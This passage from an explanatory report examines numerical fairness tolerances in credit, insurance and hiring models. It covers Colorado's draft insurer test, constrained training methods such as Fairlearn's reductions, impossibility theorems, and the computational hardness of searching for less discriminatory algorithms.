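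But the monitor acknowledged that a court could instead require the alternative to match the baseline's measured accuracy, and that a court or agency might sometimes require a lender to accept a larger loss of accuracy than the monitor had recommended. Since then, the Office of Legal Counsel has endorsed a strict reading of "equally effective" for employment, and the federal consumer finance regulator has removed disparate impact from its lending rules. Both changes support Upstart's position, but neither settles what the credit statute requires.

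### Why equal performance is such a strict standard

A lender usually chooses its baseline because it scored best on the lender's preferred measure. Any alternative must then match the winner of a contest it has already lost. Suppose a lender trains 1,000 models, and their accuracy follows a bell curve with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The best model scores 81%, and the lender makes it the baseline. The number of other models that qualify depends heavily on the performance tolerance:

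| Accuracy the lender will give up | Other models that qualify |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 0.1 points | About 1 |
| 0.5 points | About 47 |
| 1 point | About 500 |

If disparity is unrelated to accuracy and the baseline's disparity is typical, about half of the qualifying models will have less disparity than the baseline. A tolerance of half a point therefore gives the lender more than 20 models that are less discriminatory. With no tolerance it has none, even if some rejected models would have greatly reduced the disparity.

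Some of the best-scoring model's lead is also luck. When a lender picks the best of 1,000 models by test score, it tends to pick one that happened to suit the test data and will probably do slightly worse on new applicants. Requiring an alternative to match that score therefore sets a standard the baseline may not meet on new applicants.

Lenders sometimes find models that are more accurate and less discriminatory, particularly if they didn't search thoroughly the first time. Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists that alternatives perform equally well would rarely adopt one, which could make even elaborate testing "window-dressing".

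### What other lenders do

Most lenders keep these decisions private. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American financial institutions test for discrimination. The participants came from dozens of organisations, but none worked for a smaller lender or a state regulator.

Every participant at a lender covered by the credit discrimination laws described a compliance team. Most lenders examined their riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, more closely than the rest. Their tests included adverse impact ratios, standardised mean differences and marginal effects, which estimate how much belonging to a group changes the probability of an outcome. Lenders generally looked for disparities that were both statistically and practically significant, but their definitions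 of disparate impact and their cut-offs for further investigation differed.

One lender based its threshold on past default rates. It compared each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and considered the model low risk if it didn't widen the gap between groups. Under that test, even a very large disparity can pass if it matches the past one. Another lender often didn't test models built from ordinary credit data, partly because its lawyers weren't sure what they would change in response to the results.

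Lenders also differed in how hard they searched for less discriminatory alternatives. Most participants described removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the least discriminatory one whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the baseline's. Others worked with firms that allowed no loss in performance. One participant complained that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score as meaningful.

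What a 2% tolerance allows depends on how a lender measures performance. Many lenders use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model separates defaulters from other borrowers more clearly. One participant described modellers with a baseline KS of 0.50 who rejected alternatives scoring 0.40, 0.48 and 0.49. A tolerance of 2% of the baseline would allow the 0.49 model, and a tolerance of two percentage points would also allow the 0.48 model. Other lenders use simple accuracy or forecast losses in dollars, so two firms that both report a 2% tolerance may be accepting very different reductions in performance.

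Participants also accused lenders of inconsistency. A lender may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but refuse to accept a much smaller loss to reduce a disparity. Relman Colfax had made the same point, and thought such a lender would struggle to explain in court why the smaller loss was unacceptable. The lender could answer that it tolerates the decline only because retraining is expensive. That answer is weaker when the lender is building a new model anyway and can choose between two finished versions.

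Business executives usually made the final decision, and they could overrule the compliance team and accept the legal risk. Several participants wanted regulators to set a number, because without one every negotiation over performance had to start from scratch. But Black and colleagues found that the lack of a number had also let some firms try more effective methods.

Participants said examinations by federal regulators motivated this work more than private lawsuits did. The interviews took place before the regulator removed disparate impact from its lending rules, so lenders may now be doing less of it.

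### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado tried to write numerical thresholds into law. A 2021 act prohibits insurers from using outside data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate, and has the state's insurance commissioner adopt the rules (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). The state's Division of Insurance released a draft test for life insurers on 27 September 2023 (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers*, 2023).

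The draft, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, covered insurers that use information such as credit scores, shopping habits or home ownership. An insurer would estimate each applicant's race from names and location, then test its approvals in this order:

1. Estimate the difference in approval rates between white applicants and Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants. The insurer may adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy.
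2. Stop if the difference is not statistically significant, meaning that its p-value is 0.05 or more.
3. Stop if the difference is less than five percentage points.
4. Otherwise, test which outside variables contribute to the difference.

The test for prices was similar. An insurer would have to examine its variables if a group's premium per $1,000 of cover differed significantly from white customers' and was at least 5% above the average for all policies.

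Colorado's five-point cut-off and the monitor's ratio of 0.90 are equivalent only when the comparison group's approval rate is 50%. At higher rates, Colorado's cut-off is stricter. If an insurer approves 60% of white applicants and 54.5% of Black applicants, the gap is 5.5 points and the ratio is 0.91, so only Colorado's test requires further work. If it approves 40% of white applicants and 35.5% of Black applicants, the gap is 4.5 points and the ratio is 0.89, so only the monitor's test does. Colorado also adjusts for age and other factors, which could make a gap look smaller than it would under the monitor's method.

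A small insurer could pass even if its disparity was not small. If approval rates were 90% for one group and 85% for the other, the gap would be statistically significant only with about 330 or more people in each group, before any adjustments. An insurer with fewer applicants could stop at the second step.

The draft was severe for insurers above the cut-offs. They would run a regression on all their variables, then add the applicants' estimated race and run it again. If the estimated effect of an outside variable changed at all, the draft treated that variable and any model using it as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer had to fix the problem immediately. In real data, adding race would almost always change the other estimates at least slightly, but the draft set no minimum size for the change and gave insurers no opportunity to justify the variable.

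An insurer with a statistically significant gap of 4.9 points would therefore have had nothing more to do, while one with a gap of 5 points would almost certainly have had to change its model. This would give insurers a strong incentive to aim for a gap just below 5 points. A better design would let the insurer justify the variable, or require a change only if the variable contributed substantially to the gap.

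Colorado has not adopted the test. The American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade association, presented its own version of the test in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The state has extended its rules on how insurers must manage these models to car and health insurers (Colorado Division of Insurance, *Notice of Adoption*).

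Those rules require insurers to describe their quantitative testing in annual reports, but the state has repeatedly waived the requirement because it hasn't decided what the testing should be. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers for 2024 and 2025 and said it expected the descriptions in later years. In June 2026 the Division reissued the bulletin with no end date for the waiver. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers and lasts until the state adopts testing rules for each type of insurance.

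## What does a fairness tolerance do when a model is trained under it?

Upstart's monitor and Colorado's insurance regulator applied their thresholds to finished models. A developer can also put the threshold inside the training procedure, so that the learning algorithm looks for the most accurate model whose disparity stays within it. In its simplest form, the problem is:

minimise the error rate, subject to |*a* − *b*| ≤ ε

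Here *a* and *b* are the two groups' selection rates and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.02, the algorithm can return any model whose selection rates differ by no more than two percentage points. Although ε is only one of several technical settings in the code, it largely determines how far apart the two groups' selection rates will be in the finished model.

### From similar people to similar rates

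*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) sets out an early version of this problem. A firm, such as a credit card company, picks the model that best serves its business from those that give similar people similar chances. Someone else, ideally a regulator, supplies a measure of how different any two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two applicants are 0.02 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most two percentage points.

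Dwork and colleagues also defined statistical parity "up to bias ε", which for a yes-or-no decision means that the groups' selection rates are within ε of each other. They didn't think parity was enough, because a firm could meet it by picking unqualified members of a group, then point to their failures as a reason to exclude the group in future.

Under the main rule in "Fairness Through Awareness", nobody has to choose a tolerance for groups. Suppose each member of one group is paired with a member of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If that average is 0.03, no model that obeys the rule can produce a gap of more than three percentage points. This limit is easier to defend than a round number because it depends on how much the groups differ in ways that matter to the task. But it requires a distance measure, and "Fairness Through Awareness" acknowledges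 that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of the proposal. Later methods for training under group constraints keep the tolerance ε but don't use distances.

### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to impose such constraints using almost any learning algorithm. They turn the problem into a series of ordinary training runs, each with different penalties. Their constraint compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate. Exact parity would require a difference of zero, and they replace the zero with ε. The method then works as follows:

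1. Attach a price to every constraint. The opening prices cancel out, so the first run produces the ordinary, most accurate model.
2. Measure each group's selection rate under that model. Raise the price of any constraint that the model violates by more than ε, and lower the others.
3. Train a new model on the same data with the new prices, which make it more costly to select people from a group with too high a rate and less costly to select people from a group with too low a rate.
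4. Repeat, keeping every model, and stop when another round could improve the combination of all the models only slightly.

Suppose half the applicants are men, and the first model selects too many of them. If the penalty for a mistake is 1, training might add 0.2 to the penalty for selecting any man and subtract 0.2 from the penalty for selecting any woman. A model with each applicant's sex as an input then minimizes its expected penalty by selecting men whose chance of being qualified is above 60% and women whose chance is above 40%, instead of 50% for everyone. Title VII forbids different cut-offs by sex, so an American employer would at least have to keep sex out of the model's inputs. The method allows this because it requires group data only during training, but the model must then rely on inputs that correlate with sex to reduce the disparity.

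Training under the tolerance produces a set of models, and the software picks one at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants can get different answers. An employer that prefers a single fixed model may have to accept lower accuracy or a disparity slightly above the tolerance.

Agarwal and colleagues introduced ε to allow for sampling error, because selection rates in the training data differ slightly from the true ones. In their analysis, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people in a group's data. They also let a developer add a deliberate allowance for disparity to the same side of the constraint. In their experiments, a single ε between 0.001 and 0.1 controlled the trade-off between accuracy and parity.

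A single fairness tolerance can cover both sampling noise in the data and the disparity a developer is willing to accept, and these need different justifications. A firm that collects ten times as much data should cut its allowance for noise by about two-thirds, but the extra data gives it no reason to change the disparity it accepts.

#### The setting in Fairlearn

In Fairlearn, a free software library that implements this method, the `difference_bound` setting determines the permitted disparity. The examples in Fairlearn's *Reductions* guide set it to 0.01. A separate setting, `eps`, has a default of 0.01, which a developer could easily mistake for a one-point limit on the gap. Since version 0.5.0, `eps` has only capped the penalty weights used in training, which affects how far the result may overshoot the permitted disparity.

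Even that setting limits each group's distance from the overall rate, and so limits the gap between groups only indirectly. If men and women apply in equal numbers, one group can be one percentage point above the overall rate and the other one point below, for a gap of two points. If 90% of applicants are men, the overall rate is close to the men's rate, and the gap can be at most about 1.1 points. The same 0.01 tolerance therefore permits almost twice the disparity in a balanced pool.

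### Why the gap ends up at the limit

If the most accurate model has a gap smaller than ε, the constraint changes nothing. If its gap is larger, the most accurate model the constraint permits will have a gap of exactly ε.

Suppose the tolerance is two points and a model has a gap of one point. The developer could lower its overall error rate by sending a few randomly chosen applicants to the unconstrained model, which makes fewer errors. The gap would rise slightly but stay under two points, so the one-point model isn't the most accurate one permitted.

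We should therefore expect the finished model to have a disparity as large as the tolerance allows. Justice Brennan feared that legislators would aim for whatever range the law tolerated, and training a model under a tolerance leads to the same result mathematically, without anyone intending it.

A simple example shows what the allowance buys. A model estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified and selects everyone above 50%, which comes to 55% of men and 45% of women. Near the cut-off, each percentage point of estimated chance contains 1% of each group. The developer narrows the gap by raising the men's cut-off and lowering the women's by the same amount:

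| Tolerance | Gap in the best model | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 10 points | None |
| 5 points | 5 points | 0.06 points |
| 2 points | 2 points | 0.16 points |
| 1 point | 1 point | 0.20 points |
| Zero | 0 points | 0.25 points |

Accuracy falls faster as the gap narrows, and closing the last percentage point reduces accuracy 19 times as much as closing the first. Predictions near 50% are almost guesses, so changing those decisions adds few errors. Closing the gap further means rejecting men who are more clearly qualified and selecting women who are less so.

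This is a reasonable argument for a small tolerance, since it lets the firm avoid the part of the reduction that lowers accuracy most. But in this example even a zero tolerance lowers accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that most methods greatly reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy in data on income, reoffending and the bar exam. The loss was larger in Dutch census data on occupations. A developer can calculate this curve for its own model before choosing ε, which is much better than copying 0.01 from an example.

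### Tolerances smaller than the noise

A developer can set ε to any value, but the test data may be unable to show whether the model meets it. With 500 people per group and selection rates near 50%, the standard error of the measured gap between the groups is about 3 percentage points. If the true gap is zero, the measured gap will still exceed one point in about three tests out of four, and if the true gap is five points, the measured gap will be within one point about 7% of the time. A report that a model "satisfies ε = 0.01" on such a sample is therefore weak evidence that its true gap is within one point.

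The research data have the same limitation. One dataset in Agarwal and colleagues' 2018 experiments had 7,918 people, a quarter of whom were set aside for testing. Even with equal-sized groups, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 percentage points at selection rates near 50%. The smallest tolerance they tried, 0.001, permits a gap of at most 0.2 points. It was useful for tracing the trade-off between error and disparity, but the test set was too small to confirm a gap of that size.

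Testing more people helps a developer prove that a gap is below a limit only if the model was trained to a tighter tolerance than that limit. If the measured rates were identical, an equivalence test could show that the gap is under one point with about 13,500 people per group. But a model trained to a one-point tolerance may have a true gap of about one point. In that case, a fresh sample will show a gap above one point about half the time, and the equivalence test will pass only about 5% of the time, however many people the developer tests.

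A firm that wants to prove its gap is under two points should therefore train to a tighter tolerance. If its true gap is one point, it needs about 31,000 people per group for an 80% chance of passing the test.

### When the tolerance depends on a group's size

A model can treat men and women equally, and Black and white applicants equally, while treating a group defined by both race and sex very badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex. A model that selects all the Black men and white women and nobody else selects 50% of each race and each sex, but no Black women.

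*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common fairness methods often met their constraints for single characteristics but left substantial gaps for combinations of them.

Kearns and colleagues therefore apply the constraint to a very large number of subgroups at once. For each subgroup, their rule is:

group's share of the population × |group's selection rate − overall rate| ≤ limit

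The multiplication gives small groups a much larger allowance. These are the results with a limit of 0.005:

| Group's share of the population | Largest permitted difference from the overall rate | Decisions affected in a pool of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 500 |
| 10% | 5 points | 500 |
| 2% | 25 points | 500 |
| 1% | 50 points | 500 |

As the last column shows, the limit applies to the number of people affected, like the shortfall that some courts consider, and that number is the same for every subgroup. A developer who saw only "0.005" might not realise that, with an overall rate of 50%, this limit allows a model to reject every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants.

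Some allowance for small groups is unavoidable, because with enough subgroups to check, a few will have large gaps by chance. If any set of people can count as a group, every imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues say that very small groups must be ignored to get reliable estimates, and the 1978 guidelines excused employers from assessing groups below 2% for a similarly practical reason.

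But noise doesn't justify an allowance this large. In a pool of 100,000, a 1% group has 1,000 members, and the standard error of its selection rate is at most 1.6 points, so a 50-point difference is more than 30 standard errors. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of group size, so it is about seven times as large for a 1% group as for a 50% group, while the permitted difference is 50 times as large. A developer using this rule could also cap the difference for every group large enough to measure.

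### When training uses a substitute for the real gap

Selection rates are hard to use in the many learning algorithms that improve a model gradually. A small change in the model's scores usually changes nobody's result, but occasionally it moves someone across the cut-off and the rate jumps. Many methods therefore replace the gap in selection rates with a smoother approximation, called a relaxation, and apply the tolerance to that instead.

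A common relaxation compares the groups' average scores. It can be badly wrong, as a tiny example shows:

| | Scores | Average | Pass at 55 | Pass at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60, 60, 60, 60, 10 | 50 | 80% | 80% |
| Women | 48, 48, 48, 48, 58 | 50 | 20% | 100% |

The averages are equal, so the model satisfies the relaxed constraint even with ε = 0. With a cut-off of 55, women pass at a quarter of the men's rate. With a cut-off of 45, they pass more often than men. Moving the cut-off reverses the disparity in pass rates but doesn't change the relaxed measure.

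In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020), Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg trained models on census records, varying both the tolerance and the complexity of the model. A tighter tolerance reduced the real gap between groups' results when the model was simple but had no effect on it when the model was complex. A complex model can equalise the groups' average scores by changing the scores of a few people, while nearly everyone's result stays the same.

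Other relaxations follow the real gap more closely but have their own problems. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) describes one that uses two smooth functions to keep the gap within the tolerance in both directions. When Lohaus and colleagues tried bounds of this type on an illustrative dataset, no model could satisfy them unless the tolerance was above 1.13. The difference between two selection rates cannot exceed 1, so a tolerance that high allows any gap.

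The same paper proposes SearchFair, which still uses a relaxation during training but checks the real gap after each run. It starts with one model that favours the first group and another that favours the second. It then repeatedly halves the range of penalties between them until it finds a model with almost no gap. In tests on six datasets, SearchFair and one competing method reliably brought the gap close to zero. Models trained with the average-score relaxation often kept large gaps, even with the tolerance set to zero.

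Equalising selection rates wasn't always worthwhile. On the census data, every method that did so produced a model close to one that gives everyone the same answer.

The reductions method avoids this problem because it measures actual selection rates before adjusting the penalties. With any other method, we can infer little about the finished model from ε until we count how many people the model selects from each group.

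### What a tolerance does to the impossibility results

Selection rates are only one criterion of fairness, and a developer may want a model to meet several. In 2016, researchers proved that some of the most common criteria conflict. The proof came amid a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of being rearrested. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at the same rate.

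Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that both sides could be right. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who won't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

The proof is short. Call a group's base rate *r*, the share of its members who will have the outcome. Let *y* be the average score of those members and *x* the average score of the rest. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score must equal its base rate:

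(1 − *r*)*x* + *ry* = *r*

This means *x* = 1 − *y* when the base rate is 50%, and *x* = ⅔(1 − *y*) when it is 40%. If *x* and *y* must be the same in both groups, the only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Unless the model is perfect or the base rates are equal, at least one condition fails.

#### Almost meeting every criterion

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a model meets all three conditions to within a relative error of ε, either the base rates must be close or the predictions must be nearly perfect, to within

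√ε × max(1, 3√ε + ¾)

For ε = 0.01, this comes to about 0.105, so a model could meet every condition to within 1% only if the base rates were within 10.5 percentage points of each other or the average score of people with the outcome was at least 0.895. Because of the square root, the theorem rules out much less than such a small tolerance might suggest. It doesn't prove that a suitable model exists in the cases it leaves open.

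A tolerance in percentage points leaves even more room. Suppose a calibrated model scores job applicants on their chance of doing well:

| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 40% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of those who would do well | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Average score of those who wouldn't | 0.25 | 0.20 |

These scores satisfy the equation for both groups. The groups differ by five points in each row, so a developer with a five-point tolerance could report that the model meets all three conditions. But the difference in the second row is 25% in relative terms, so the model would badly fail a 1% relative tolerance. As with pass rates, a difference can look small or large depending on whether the developer subtracts or divides.

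#### How much room a small margin creates

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility results matter less in practice because few people insist on exact equality. They first considered a model's accuracy, its false positive rate (how often it selects people who don't qualify) and its false negative rate (how often it rejects people who do). Let *m* be the margin allowed on each measure, and *D* the difference in base rates. The share of all possible pairs of error rates that can meet the three criteria is

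4*m*/*D* − 4*m*²/*D*²

This holds until *m* reaches half of *D*, when the margin admits every pair. If base rates differ by 20 points, a one-point margin admits 19% of the pairs, a two-point margin 36% and a five-point margin 75%. With no margin, the share is zero. These percentages include many useless models, such as ones that are usually wrong, so they don't show how many good models a developer could choose from.

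Bell and colleagues then replaced accuracy with precision, the share of selected people who really qualify. This version has no simple formula, so they used a computer to count the feasible combinations on a grid. The count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a ten-point margin. With a five-point margin, many combinations were feasible as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. More combinations were feasible when the base rates were near 50%.

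They also looked for such combinations in five real datasets, including student exams, loans and employment. In the New York employment data, where base rates ranged from about 42% to 50% across racial groups, they could meet the criteria however many people they selected. They found no solution for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. They also found none for the Ukrainian-language exam, where the rates for boys and girls were only 6.4 percentage points apart but one rate was 2.5 times the other.

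These experiments show that a suitable selection exists, but a lender or employer would have a harder time finding one, because they have to predict the true outcomes that the software was given. Adding subgroups can also make the criteria harder to meet. If a developer splits racial groups by sex, for example, the largest difference in base rates between any two groups stays the same or grows.

A margin also doesn't show which group is at a disadvantage. In the example with job applicants, people from the group with the lower base rate get lower scores whether or not they would do well. The equation implies that some disadvantage of this kind is unavoidable unless prediction is perfect, because at least one of the two averages must be lower for that group. Qualified people from that group score five points lower on average, and if similar models are used by several employers, they will be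 at a disadvantage each time they apply.

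## How does a minimum improvement change the search for a less discriminatory algorithm?

A training tolerance limits the disparity of one model. A firm that already has a baseline model must also ask whether another model would serve it equally well with a smaller disparity. If any reduction counts, the firm can never be sure that a plaintiff won't find a model with a slightly smaller disparity. A minimum improvement would let the firm disregard trivial reductions, and some computer scientists argue that it would also make the search much easier.

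### Equal accuracy, different disparities

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. Two models each make 40 mistakes, so both are 80% accurate:

| | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 men | 20 women | 70% | 30% |
| Model B | 10 men, 10 women | 10 men, 10 women | 50% | 50% |

Developers make many choices when they build a model, such as which variables to include and how to fill in missing data, and different choices can lead to different but equally accurate models. This is called model multiplicity. Chance in training also matters. Repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, can produce a noticeably different disparity, as Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less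 Discriminatory Algorithms*.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) claims that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists. The paper treats two models as equally accurate if their scores differ by no more than a small threshold, so its claim already relies on a performance tolerance.

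A search may not find a large improvement. A very accurate model has few mistakes to redistribute between groups. If 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would repay, a model that makes only four mistakes can't bring the gap in approval rates below six percentage points, because each mistake changes one group's rate by one point. Developers also don't know in advance which changes will reduce a disparity most, and trying them takes time and money.

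Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that firms should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search before they deploy a model with a disparate impact. A plaintiff usually lacks the data and expertise to build a better model. The developer already trains and compares many versions to find the most accurate one, so also comparing their disparities adds little work.

Title VII seems to leave the search for a less discriminatory alternative to the plaintiff, although the history is less clear. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show there was no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court said the plaintiff could prove such an alternative after the employer had justified its practice. Black, Koepke and colleagues regard this as a passing remark that gave plaintiffs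 another way to prove their case without relieving employers of their own burden. The 1978 guidelines still called for employers to look for alternatives when they validated a test.

In 1991, Congress wrote into the statute the plaintiff's option of proving an alternative practice. It defined that term by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision made such claims harder. This definition leaves room to argue that a practice isn't "necessary" if the employer could easily have found a better one. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion, the plaintiff must prove the alternative.

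Employers who voluntarily adopt an alternative also have to avoid discriminating against the group the original algorithm favoured. King and Wang (2024) think an employer can lawfully constrain how an algorithm analyses its training data, but not whom it selects.

### What a plaintiff would have to show

A firm with a duty to search for a less discriminatory algorithm needs a definition of one. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) first show that good results on existing data are not enough. Suppose a plaintiff has the data a lender used to develop its model, including who repaid, and a list of everyone who applied later. The plaintiff could propose a rule that approves everyone in the development data who repaid, rejects everyone in it who didn't, and approves every later applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first dataset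 and has no disparity on the second, but no lender could use it.

A judge would easily spot that trick. But a complex model can do something similar by memorising its data, and there is no clear line between memorising and learning. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an LDA as a model that can reasonably be projected, on new applicants, to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a "significantly lower" disparity in selection rates.

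Developers normally make such projections by testing a model on data they have set aside. In a lawsuit, no unseen data remain because the plaintiff has already seen all of it. The judge has to consider other evidence, such as whether the plaintiff's model is much more complex than the firm's and therefore more likely to have memorised its data.

The choice of data also matters because two models may look identical during development, and the one the firm picks may later turn out to have the larger disparity. Laufer and colleagues would judge the firm's past conduct only on what it could have known at the time. Later data are more useful for deciding which model the firm should use from now on, but using them to judge its original choice could make it liable for a disparity it had no way to foresee.

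The definition doesn't specify how much lower "significantly lower" is. To find out how hard the search can be, Laufer and colleagues first analyse a stricter version in which any reduction counts.

### Why an exact search can be hard

Suppose a lender's applicants fall into types, such as people with the same income and credit history, and the lender knows how many men and women belong to each type and how likely they are to repay. A model approves or rejects each type as a whole. The lender wants to know whether any model is at least as useful as its baseline and has a smaller gap between men and women.

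Laufer and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and whether one exists is the open question known as P versus NP.

The proof uses a well-known NP-complete problem called subset sum. Given a list of positive and negative numbers, the task is to find some that add up to exactly zero. The proof turns any such list into a lending problem. For the numbers 5, 8, 6, −3 and −10, the applicants would be:

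| Type | Number | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| D | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| E | −10 | 0 | 20 |
| F | None | 1 | 0 |

Everyone in the table would repay. The population also includes people who wouldn't repay, just enough to make the numbers of men and women equal. Approving them would harm the lender too much to be worthwhile.

The baseline approves only type F, so it approves one more man than women. Types A to E contain even numbers of people, so any combination of them produces a difference of 0, 2, 4 or more. Adding type F makes the difference odd, and therefore at least 1. A model can beat the baseline only by reducing the difference to zero, which requires finding numbers in the list that sum to zero. Here 5 + 8 − 3 − 10 = 0, so the better model approves types A, B, D and E, with 26 men and 26 women.

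A computer can easily check the 32 combinations of five types. But each extra type doubles that number, and 50 types have about a million billion combinations. A firm might therefore argue that the law can't expect it to find the least discriminatory model.

This defence has weaknesses. The proof concerns the hardest possible cases, which may be nothing like a real lender's. It also assumes that everyone of the same type gets the same answer. If the lender could approve some types by lottery, the problem would become a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But lotteries are a poor fit for lending because a rejected applicant could apply again, as Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) point out in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*.

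### Ignoring a gap of 0.01

Laufer and colleagues propose making the search easier by ignoring very small improvements. In their example, the baseline model's disparity is 0.01, or one percentage point, larger than the least discriminatory model's, a difference they suggest we might treat as legally and ethically de minimis. If a plaintiff had to show a larger improvement, a firm could protect itself by finding a model whose disparity is within 0.01 of the least discriminatory model's. A plaintiff who did find a larger improvement would have evidence that the firm hadn't searched thoroughly.

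Their formal version, Definition 4, requires an alternative to be at least as useful as the baseline and to satisfy:

alternative's disparity < baseline's disparity ÷ (1 + ε)

They state that a computer can find such a model in time bounded by *O*(*n*³/ε). Doubling *n*, the size of the problem, multiplies the bound by eight, and halving ε doubles it. They leave the proof as an exercise because it resembles known methods for subset sum. An earlier version, *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), also leaves it as an exercise.

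#### A difference or a ratio

The example treats 0.01 as a difference between two disparities, but the formula uses a ratio. The same one-point difference corresponds to very different values of ε:

| Baseline's disparity | Best model's disparity | Matching value of ε | Reduction needed if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0002 |
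| 0.01 | 0 | None is large enough | 0.0001 |

A developer might put 0.01 into the formula, expecting to ignore any improvement smaller than one percentage point. But if the baseline's disparity was ten points, the developer would have to act on an improvement of a tenth of a point.

The last row shows a more serious problem. If an equally useful model has no disparity, it satisfies the formula for every value of ε, so even a baseline with a disparity of 0.0001 would not be close enough.

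Such cases may be common, at least in theory. Laufer and colleagues show that someone who knows every applicant's true outcome and can use lotteries can find a zero-disparity rule as useful as any baseline that isn't extremely accurate. They measure usefulness as the share of qualified people a model selects minus a weighted share of the unqualified people it selects, so a perfect model scores 1. In one of their examples, 15 of 35 people in one group and 5 of 15 in the other are qualified. If the two shares are weighted equally, a zero-disparity rule can match any baseline that scores up to about 0.95.

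The ratio doesn't make the hard lending problem easier either. Only a model with a gap of zero beats that baseline, whether ε is 0.01 or 100, so the lender still has to find numbers that sum to exactly zero. Standard approximation methods for subset sum, such as the one by Gál, Jang and colleagues, find a total within a small percentage of a positive target. When the target is zero, that margin is also zero, so these methods would have to find an exact solution.

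#### What *n* counts

The claimed running time also depends on what *n* means. Laufer and colleagues define it as the population size, but in their simulation they use the same expression for the number of applicant types.

If *n* is the number of people, the lender doesn't need a tolerance. It can go through the types one at a time, recording the most useful model for each possible gap. The lender can't approve a fraction of a person, so the number of possible gaps is limited and the search takes at most about *n*³ steps. *Subset Sum Made Simple* (Koiliaris and Xu, 2018) explains how this method, dynamic programming, solves subset sum quickly when the numbers are small. The hard cases of subset sum have enormous numbers, which here correspond to enormous populations.

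If *n* is the number of types, the claim would be very surprising, because a method that always met the bound could solve any subset sum problem quickly, and that would prove P = NP. The ratio in Definition 4 is therefore either unnecessary or not enough.

An absolute tolerance works much better. With 50 types and a tolerance of 0.01, the lender can round each type's contribution to the gap to the nearest 0.0002. That leaves about 10,000 possible totals to track, so the search takes about 500,000 steps instead of a million billion. Because of rounding, the chosen model's disparity can be above the smallest possible disparity, but by at most 0.01, which is what the firm needs. In the lending problem above, if there are 200 men and 200 women, the baseline's gap is 0.005, which is already below the tolerance, so the lender doesn't have to search.

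The argument for a de minimis amount is therefore sound if ε is a difference in percentage points. A ratio can still be useful for describing an improvement, since cutting a gap from two points to one halves it, but defining ε as a ratio can't guarantee an easy search.

#### The simulation

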